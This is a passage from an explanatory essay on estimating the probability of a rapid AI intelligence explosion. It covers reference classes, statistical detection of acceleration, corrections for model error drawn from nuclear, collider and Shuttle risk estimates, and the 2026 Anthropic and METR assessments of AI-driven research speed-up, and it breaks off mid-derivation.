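People often argue that since experts underestimated AI on tests, they must be underestimating an explosion too. A small error in the middle of a forecast can indeed cause a large one at the edge. Suppose the analyst pictures her uncertainty about AI's fastest pace before 2032 as a bell curve on some suitable scale. For her 2% to be right, a factor of 6 must lie about two standard deviations above the centre. If the centre should be half a standard deviation higher, the 2% becomes 6%. If it should be a full standard deviation higher, the 2% becomes 15%, and if it should be half a standard deviation lower, 0.5%. (The curve is illustrative.)

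But the forecasters were wrong about test scores, while the curve describes the pace of research. A surprising score should shift the curve only to the extent that the test measures what limits research. METR built RE-Bench to measure the automation of AI research, and at the end of 2025, AI scored above the human experts on it. Yet Cotra wrote in her forecasts for 2026 that if a company dismissed all its technical staff and left the work to AI, progress "would basically grind to a halt". Epoch AI suggests this gap exists because RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

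An assessor should also ask why a particular sceptic gave a low probability. A sceptic who gave 2% because he thought AI would not master difficult programming for ten years should raise his estimate considerably, since the test results refute his reason. But a better score on MATH is almost irrelevant if his reason was that experiments need scarce chips. An analyst who starts at 2% can reasonably raise her estimate somewhat on this evidence, but multiplying it by the size of past errors in predicting test scores would assume that forecasts of rapid self-improvement are wrong by a similar factor, which is in doubt.

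### Choosing a reference class

Without a record of explosions, the analyst could count something similar. A reference class is a set of cases that she treats as comparable to the one she wants to forecast. A simple rule for turning a count into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event happened in $s$ of $n$ cases, the probability that it happens in the next one is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

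The extra 1 and 2 keep the answer above zero when nothing has happened yet. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so there have been 14 five-year periods, none with an intelligence explosion. The rule gives 1/16, or about 6%, for the next five years. Other classes give very different answers (the counts are rough or invented, and only illustrate the method):

| Reference class | Count | Probability |
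|---|---|---|
| Five-year periods since 1956 | 0 of 14 | 6% |
| The same, counting research done instead of years | 0 of 14, and the next five years equal all 14 | 48% |
| Past technologies that made three years of progress in six months | 0 of 50 | 2% |
| Five-year periods since the start of farming in which world economic growth shifted to a much faster path | 2 of 2,400 | 0.12% |
| Dated predictions of an explosion that came true | 0 of 2 | 25% |

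The answers differ by a factor of almost 400, and there is an argument for each reference class. Counting research instead of years makes sense if explosions come from research, because the field now does far more of it each year than it did in 1960. An engineer would most naturally compare AI with past technologies, but none of them did research on itself, which is the reason for expecting AI to be different. A single disputed case can also double the result. The cost of DNA sequencing suddenly began to fall much faster in 2008, when new machines came into use. If the analyst counts that as a "yes", her 2% for past technologies becomes 4%. The two great accelerations of the world economy, farming and industry, each took generations, so it is debatable whether they resemble an event that lasts six months.

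The two failed predictions provide almost no statistical evidence, because with so few cases the 25% comes almost entirely from the rule's starting assumption. One prediction is Good's, and the other dates from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade. Von Foerster's example is more useful as a warning about method, since his curve fitted the past well even though the trend was about to end.

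The analyst cannot calculate which reference class is right. But an adviser who says 0.1% and one who says 48% may agree on every historical fact, so she can ask each of them why their chosen cases resemble AI.

### Spotting an acceleration in a short record

A forecaster without a track record might hope to watch for the first signs of an explosion instead. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how soon such signs could become clear. They start from the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, with $r$ at about 1.39, and make progress random. Improvements arrive at unpredictable moments, each multiplies the quality of the software by the same factor, and better software makes the next improvement arrive sooner on average.

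In this model an explosion still happens if and only if $r$ is above 1, but its date becomes uncertain. Without randomness, quality would become infinite after 16.7 months. That date hardly changes if progress consists of many 1% improvements, because the randomness mostly cancels out, but it could be much earlier or later if progress consists of a few large breakthroughs. Even for an observer who knows the model fully, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining.

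Li and colleagues then imagine an observer who has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a small amount $\ell$, the observer must see about

$$n \approx 3.19\;\ell^{-2/3}$$

improvements before deciding. At first the two kinds of progress look almost identical, because the early waiting times differ little and chance hides the difference. The exact results for four sizes of improvement are:

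| Each improvement | 90% range for the explosion, months | Improvements needed | Expected months until decision | Expected months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

With 1% improvements, the observer can decide when progress is about 1.7 times as fast as at the start, which is early enough to act. With doublings, progress is more than six times as fast as at the start after the seventh doubling, but the observer needs nine to decide. In that case, an official who waited for statistical proof would get it after progress had reached the speed that worries the analyst.

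This observer has unrealistic advantages. They know the original pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, they see every improvement as soon as it occurs, and they know that any acceleration began on the first day. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations is enough. Real observers also can't say what counts as one improvement. For example, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI system, in 372 families of related results, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The release could be counted as 719 advances, 372, or far fewer.

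Li and colleagues stress that the months in the table are not forecasts. Their model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, as well as evidence that real observers have, such as company records of how much research AI does. All the results also depend on the size of a typical improvement, which nobody has measured. For an analyst, a short series of test scores with no visible acceleration is only weak evidence that acceleration has not begun.

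### Questions that resolve sooner

The analyst can get better evidence from events that are closer in time and less lopsided in probability. Suppose she asks whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system will succeed at half of a set of research projects that take a human a month. She thinks this 40% likely. If it happens, she will put her main event at 4%, and if it doesn't, at 0.7%. (All these figures are illustrative.) The numbers have to agree with her overall estimate, and they do:

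$$0.4\times 4\% + 0.6\times 0.7\% \approx 2\%$$

She has committed in advance to doubling her estimate if the projects succeed, so the result will be harder to explain away.

The nearer question also lets her compare her forecasts with other people's. If a colleague gives it 70% to her 40% and the projects succeed, the likelihood ratio favours him by 70/40, or 1.75. If they fail, it favours her by 60/30, or 2. Either result would be far more informative than waiting until 2032 to compare 1% with 3%, which would give her a factor of 1.02. If the colleague's 70% were correct, about 16 independent questions with the same two forecasts would give a ratio of 20 in his favour, compared with the 230 questions needed to distinguish 3% from 1%.

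Questions that resolve early help test a forecaster's calibration only if their answers are uncertain. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 and a 5% chance that one system would outperform the top human expert in every field. Both forecasts resolve quickly, but if neither event happens, someone who gave each a 1% chance will score only slightly better than she does. Her numbers are more useful for inferring how likely she thought a rapid intelligence explosion was once AI research had been automated. She expected the expert-beating system to come mainly through that sequence, so she must have thought the explosion quite likely after automation, perhaps close to even odds.

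Good results on nearer questions would show that the analyst understands how quickly AI is gaining research skills, but they would not test the 4%. Whether those skills lead to three years of progress in six months is a separate judgement, and the 2022 tournament showed no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and subject experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

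## Adjusting for the chance that the reasoning is wrong

The analyst has no track record that would show whether 2% is right, so she has to ask how far she trusts the reasoning behind it. She combined a growth model with several guesses, and any of these could be wrong in a way she hasn't noticed. This possibility, called model error, can matter more than anything inside the model when the probability is very small.

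### A one-in-a-billion estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the soundness of the argument. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

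The report gives only $P(X\mid A)$. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would be a mistake in the report.

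One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of their papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers would still not be retracted.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

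The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. Adding one in 100,000 doubles an estimate of 0.001% but only raises 10% to 10.001%. At 2%, the correction makes little difference unless the analyst has substantial doubt about her reasoning.

### The collider case

Some people feared that particle colliders might produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself, or a black hole that would swallow the planet. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions throughout the universe, and the Moon and stars have survived them.

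One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven used this argument to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

An important argument in the safety case did turn out to be unsound. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year, which was even lower than the earlier estimate.

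The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. Any such black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays that charged black holes are harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument is needed only if the earlier ones fail, so together they make a much stronger case than any one of them.

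Their paper gave no probability, but Mangano spoke of odds below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be sure enough of an argument in physics to justify odds that low.

Ord and colleagues asked what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term of the formula must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They said nobody had given a good reason to think it was that low, but they did not claim it was higher.

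### Correcting the 2%

The analyst thinks her reasoning is 80% likely to hold. It can hold without being exactly right, as long as it is accurate enough for her question. If it fails, she gives the event a probability of 15%. Her total is then

$$0.8\times 2\% + 0.2\times 15\% = 1.6\% + 3\% = 4.6\%$$

Nearly two-thirds of this comes from the 15%, the number for which she has the least support. She can defend the 2% with growth models, and she can list their omissions to justify a 20% chance of failure. But the 15% describes a world where her best arguments are wrong. The table shows what other values would do (all these figures are illustrative):

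| Chance that the reasoning holds | Total if the event is 5% likely when it fails | If 15% | If 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 17.2% |

She also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Her 2% already allows for uncertainty about whether $r$ is above 1, because she calculated it using a 40% chance of an explosion once AI research is fully automated. The 20% should therefore cover only failures she hasn't already allowed for, such as a growth equation of the wrong form.

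### How confident estimates have fared

The US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts in 1957 and put the probability of a major reactor accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more thorough. Sixty people worked on it over three years, using fault trees, which break an accident into chains of equipment failures and combine their probabilities. The study concluded that someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, and that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five. By then, reactors of this kind had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record alone was enough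 to confidently rule out only meltdown rates above roughly 1 in 70 per reactor-year.

*The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC, recounts that a review committee later praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". The commission disowned the study's summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. The study's method came back into favour. An assessor can therefore learn a lot from a model about how something might go wrong, even if its probabilities are unreliable.

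After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Rose and Sweeting used past core meltdowns to estimate a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years, or about one every nine years with 400 reactors running. By contrast, the makers of two newer designs claimed one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for one design and per 2 million for the other, according to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* by WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. We can't use the older reactors' record to refute claims about newer ones. But Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, compared the industry's calculations with the accident record and rejected the calculations with very high confidence.

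A historical record can also be misleading. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that costly nuclear accidents became substantially less frequent after Chernobyl in 1986, whereas Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning in the data on core meltdowns. In its later study NUREG-1150, the NRC noted that engineers had since 1975 discovered new ways for reactors to fail, but also new ways to recover from failure. It advised caution about any estimate of core damage below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

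*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote after the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, reports that working engineers on the programme put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight at around 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Yet 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate for solid rockets below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

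For the main engines alone, estimates of the failure rate were:

| Source | Estimated chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The managers had also misread their own evidence. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber ring that sealed a booster joint, to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the rings should not have eroded at all, so the damage meant the design had already failed. He compared relying on earlier successful flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

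These cases justify distrust of tiny estimates, especially when the organisation that makes them wants to reassure people. But critics chose these cases because confident estimates had gone wrong, so they do not show how often such estimates fail. The analyst also cannot apply the same error factors to larger estimates. An estimate of one in 100,000 could be 1,000 times too low, but an estimate of 2% can be at most 50 times too low, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

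### Weitzman's fat tails

The formula treats reasoning as either sound or unsound. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) studies a subtler problem, in which a model has the right form but nobody knows how widely outcomes can vary.

The analyst's bell curve for AI's fastest pace shows how this works. A factor of 6 lies about two standard deviations above the centre, which gives 2%. Now suppose the curve is equally likely to be half as wide as she assumed or half as wide again. A factor of 6 is almost impossible on the narrow curve but has a probability of 8.5% on the wide one. The average is 4.3%, more than double her original figure, though the average width hasn't changed. The effect is much larger further out, where an event four standard deviations from the centre becomes about 60 times as likely, at 0.19% instead of 0.003%. (These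 widths are illustrative.)

Forecasters have to estimate the width of a probability distribution from limited observations, which rarely include extreme events. Weitzman showed that averaging over all the plausible widths produces a "fat tail", in which probability falls unusually slowly as outcomes become more extreme. More data make the tail thinner but never remove it.

Weitzman then also assumed that each further loss hurts more than the last, without limit, as people approach ruin. An extra unit of future consumption then has infinite expected value today, because people might need it so badly. He called this result the dismal theorem. He did not take the infinity literally, so he capped the possible loss at something like the value of civilisation. He found that the answer could depend heavily on the cap, which nobody knows.

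In the main reply, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus argues that the theorem's infinite result requires both fat tails and unlimited harm as consumption approaches zero. If harm were unlimited in this way, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were $10^{-1,000,000}$. He also examined falls in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The tail of that distribution was too thin to produce the infinite result unless people were more risk-averse than economists normally observe.

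In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, an answer to an earlier version of this criticism, Weitzman (2009) says he cares more about the basic idea than the mathematics he used to express it. Climate models still have to extrapolate far beyond anything people have observed. Nordhaus's criticism of the infinity is convincing, but past recessions can't show how bad an unprecedented event might be. Nordhaus himself urges careful attention to extreme events, such as asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

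The analyst needs only the first part of Weitzman's argument, because she is estimating a probability and hasn't yet asked how much a small probability should count in a decision. If she may have misjudged how much the pace of AI progress can vary, her 2% is probably too low.

### Can the correction inflate any risk?

The correction would make the government's register unreliable if the analyst used 80% and 15% for every entry. The probability of an asteroid impact, for example, would rise from one in a billion to 3%. The 15% figure is too high for asteroids because large impacts have been so rare that one would remain very unlikely even if the astronomers' calculations were wrong. The analyst therefore has to base the probability given failure on what she knows about the particular risk.

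A similar objection is that nobody could safely drop a pencil, because no argument that pencils are harmless is completely certain. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause disaster as dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply does not apply to an intelligence explosion, which has a plausible mechanism.

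*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses "Pascal's mugging", the worry that anyone could make a tiny probability decisive by describing a big enough disaster. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This is a fair reply if the estimate is 2%, but it would not apply to an estimate of one in a billion.

The guesswork is a more serious problem. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, risk managers must often rely on imprecise and disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. That justifies guessing but does not help the analyst choose between 5% and 40%. She can instead work backwards, as with the collider. Her total stays at or below 3% only if the event is at most 7% likely when her reasoning fails. Advisers may find it easier to say whether 7% is too low than to supply their own number.

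Faulty reasoning can also make an estimate too high. Almost any replacement for an estimate of one in a billion will be higher, but a replacement for 2% could plausibly be lower. If her reasoning could be wrong only by underestimating the computing power that experiments need, she might give the event a 0.5% chance if it is wrong, which would lower her overall estimate to 1.7%. A higher estimate can fall further. If the adviser who said 40% is also 80% sure of his reasoning and would say 5% without it, his corrected estimate is 33%.

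Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. If their correction would raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, a reader who thinks the argument is 90% likely to be wrong should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Naming the ways it could fail

The analyst can replace her single guess of 15% with a list of specific failures, including some that would lower the estimate. (The figures are illustrative.)

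| How the reasoning might fail | Chance of this failure | Probability of the event if so | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter AI speeds up research in ways the growth equation omits | 6% | 35% | 2.1 points |
| AI automates research much sooner than she assumed | 3% | 20% | 0.6 points |
| Experiments need much more computing power than she assumed | 6% | 0.5% | 0.03 points |
| Governments or developers slow AI down more than she assumed | 3% | 0.2% | 0.006 points |
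| Something she has not thought of | 2% | 15% | 0.3 points |

The failures add about 3 points, so her total is still 4.6%. But now an adviser can challenge a particular row. If he thinks the first failure would make the event only 10% likely, her total drops to 3.1%. The last row remains a guess, but it contributes only 0.3 points.

A second argument lowers the estimate more if it fails independently of the first. Suppose it also gives 2%, has a 20% chance of failing, and still supports the 2% figure if the first argument fails. Both then fail only 4% of the time. If the event is 15% likely when both fail, the total falls from 4.6% to about 2.5%. But if the second argument comes from forecasters who read the same growth models, the two will tend to fail together. If the chance of both failing is 15% rather than 4%, the total is about 4%.

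Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) avoided relying on one model in another way. They started from the record of reactor accidents, including near misses, then treated the *Reactor Safety Study* as one expert's opinion and considered its critics' objections when judging its credibility. The analyst could likewise treat her growth model as one expert opinion among several.

Ord and colleagues also suggest having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up two teams that repeatedly criticise each other's work. A "blue" team tries to estimate the risk objectively, while a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real. Because the analyst's 2% could be too high as well as too low, she should ask a third team to argue for a lower estimate.

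They also recommend checking a method against smaller, more common events. The analyst's reasoning led her to put the probability of a sustained threefold speed-up before the end of 2031 at 20%. If a developer achieved one by early 2028, she would have to raise her estimate of the probability of a sixfold speed-up. She should also trust the reasoning behind that estimate less, because it had implied that such an early threefold speed-up was unlikely.

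## Revising the estimate as evidence arrives: Anthropic and METR in 2026

Suppose the analyst reached her 4.6% without using any measurements from inside an AI company. In 2026 Anthropic published two reports on the risks of its own models. METR reviewed both reports' claims about automated research and spent eleven weeks studying how fast the company's research was progressing. The analyst must now decide how much these findings should change her estimate.

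### Two risk reports

In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR accepted this conclusion because of other evidence, but wrote that it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. Besides pointing out flaws in the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This objection turned out to be the most important, because the acceleration METR later found came mainly from AI systems that assist human researchers.

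Outsiders could not check much of the February case. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey.

The second report appeared in August and covered February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its models scored so high on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. Anthropic also wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not yet to twice the pace it would have had without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

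Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report that it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

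The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible for a forecaster, although it matters to a company that has promised to reassess at a factor of 2. The analyst would have learned much more from "just below 2, and possibly above" than from "not yet 2", which would also be true of a factor of 1.2.

METR reviewed the August report in November and accepted the low rating for catastrophic risk from the July models. However, it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

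### Eleven weeks of access

METR published its own measurements the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews, received benchmark scores for unreleased models, and saw data on headcount, computing power, training efficiency and how much staff used AI. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

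METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

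Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but the analyst shouldn't rely on it, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. She can instead use the fact that most of METR's team, though not all, settled on a factor of about 2 after seeing all the evidence.

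METR's independence also had some limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future by criticising the redactions.

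### Was the factor 1.9 or 1.4?

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period is close to the analyst's own baseline of 2024–25, so she can use the factor of 1.9 without converting it.

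Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before in its system cards, the technical documents it releases with new models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
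| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Alternative assumptions about that distribution give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

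The 1.4 is the most important challenge to the headline figure. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations that METR offered for the gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is just a correction and 1.9 is too high. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make a comparison across developers misleading. METR also considered a related possibility, that Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025.

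The analyst counts only gains beyond the best model anywhere, so 1.4 may be the better figure for her event even if 1.9 is right for Anthropic. If Anthropic improved slowly while others were ahead and then overtook them, part of its 1.9 reflects catching up.

But a factor of 1.4 doesn't show that Anthropic stayed below its own early-warning threshold, which uses 2018–2024 as its baseline. If progress in 2024–25 was 1.5 times as fast as in 2018–2024, as in the earlier invented example, then 1.4 times the 2024–25 pace is 2.1 times the 2018–2024 pace.

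### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up training compute faster, which answers part of an earlier objection. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might have used unusually large amounts of computing power for that model. The jump in its score would then be temporary, and later models would fall back towards the old trend. Because of the newer unreleased models, METR now considers a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Its finding about computing power doesn't address another possibility raised in the same analysis, that Anthropic might optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

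METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times if the total was 1.9, or about 1.3 times if the total was 1.4. METR called the guess substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

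In informal Slack polls, staff reported much larger gains in their own productivity. Those who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these polls very little weight because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity differs from the company's pace.

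Both numbers could be right. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers used to spend half of each project writing code and the other half waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes $0.5/12 + 0.5 \approx 0.54$ of its old time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace. Researchers can partly get around this limit by running more experiments at once, and one researcher told METR that staff now try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement.

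METR therefore looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, which is weaker than evidence that none exist. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and said it was not confident in its assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outside readers cannot compare it with the estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power.

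### A faster pace or a rising one

If a developer doubled its pace once and then held it steady, it would make two years of progress at its old pace every year but never reach the analyst's factor of 6. METR compared the average pace in two periods and found that the second was faster, but this comparison provides little evidence about whether the pace is still rising.

The distinction matters more than the exact factor. Suppose the factor was 1 in October 2025 and reached either 1.4 or 1.9 a year later. It could then stay constant, or it could rise by the same amount or be multiplied by the same number every year. The table uses simple extrapolations to illustrate the date at which each path would reach 6.

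| Factor in October 2026 | Stays constant | Same amount added each year | Same multiple each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | never | 2038 | early 2031 |
| 1.9 | never | spring 2031 | summer 2028 |

In three of the six paths, the analyst's event would happen before her deadline, and the data up to October 2026 are compatible with all six. METR saw a significant risk of even faster progress because it had found neither bottlenecks nor strong diminishing returns. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs of such contributions. If these became routine, the paths in the right-hand column would be more plausible.

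### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October, before METR published. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company specifically warned investors about recursive self-improvement. It said that successor models could inherit flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

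These warnings are weaker evidence about probability than they seem. Finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies about to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic would have had reason to include the warnings whether its research was 1.4 or 2 times as fast as before.

The company's plans are more informative. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally. An analyst who had counted on voluntary restraint by a single company should lower her probability of a slowdown, which raises her overall estimate.

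McCandlish promised another report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stands relative to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Who changed their minds

According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment led many people to expect recursive self-improvement sooner. He changed his own expectations only slightly, because he had already expected something like it. He was more surprised by how many others were surprised, including METR's own staff. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

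Both reactions can be reasonable. Someone who was 90% sure that METR would find a doubling learned very little when it did. Someone with Greenblatt's expectation had good reason to change their view of how much AI assistance speeds up research, at least if 1.9 is closer to the truth than 1.4. The size of a person's revision therefore shows how surprised they were, and someone who barely changed their estimate may still give an explosion a much higher probability than someone who changed theirs a lot.

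Cotra went further than METR's official review, judging that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold, whereas METR had called this plausible for the July models. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, extended the trend in how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. He projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter of tasks were. It also doesn't predict how fast AI would then improve, since progress could still stall after full automation.

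Mowshowitz grants that, from public models alone, a person could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. He had doubted this argument before but called it a valid claim. Naam had made the broader version of it in September, when he saw no acceleration. After November, a sceptic who keeps that position must either dispute the scores of models that only Anthropic and METR can examine or argue that benchmark gains don't carry over to research. The second argument is more promising, because many of the benchmark tasks are easy to check.

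### Working the update

Bayes' rule tells the analyst how to revise her estimate. Let $X$ be her event and $E$ the new evidence. Her odds after seeing $E$ are

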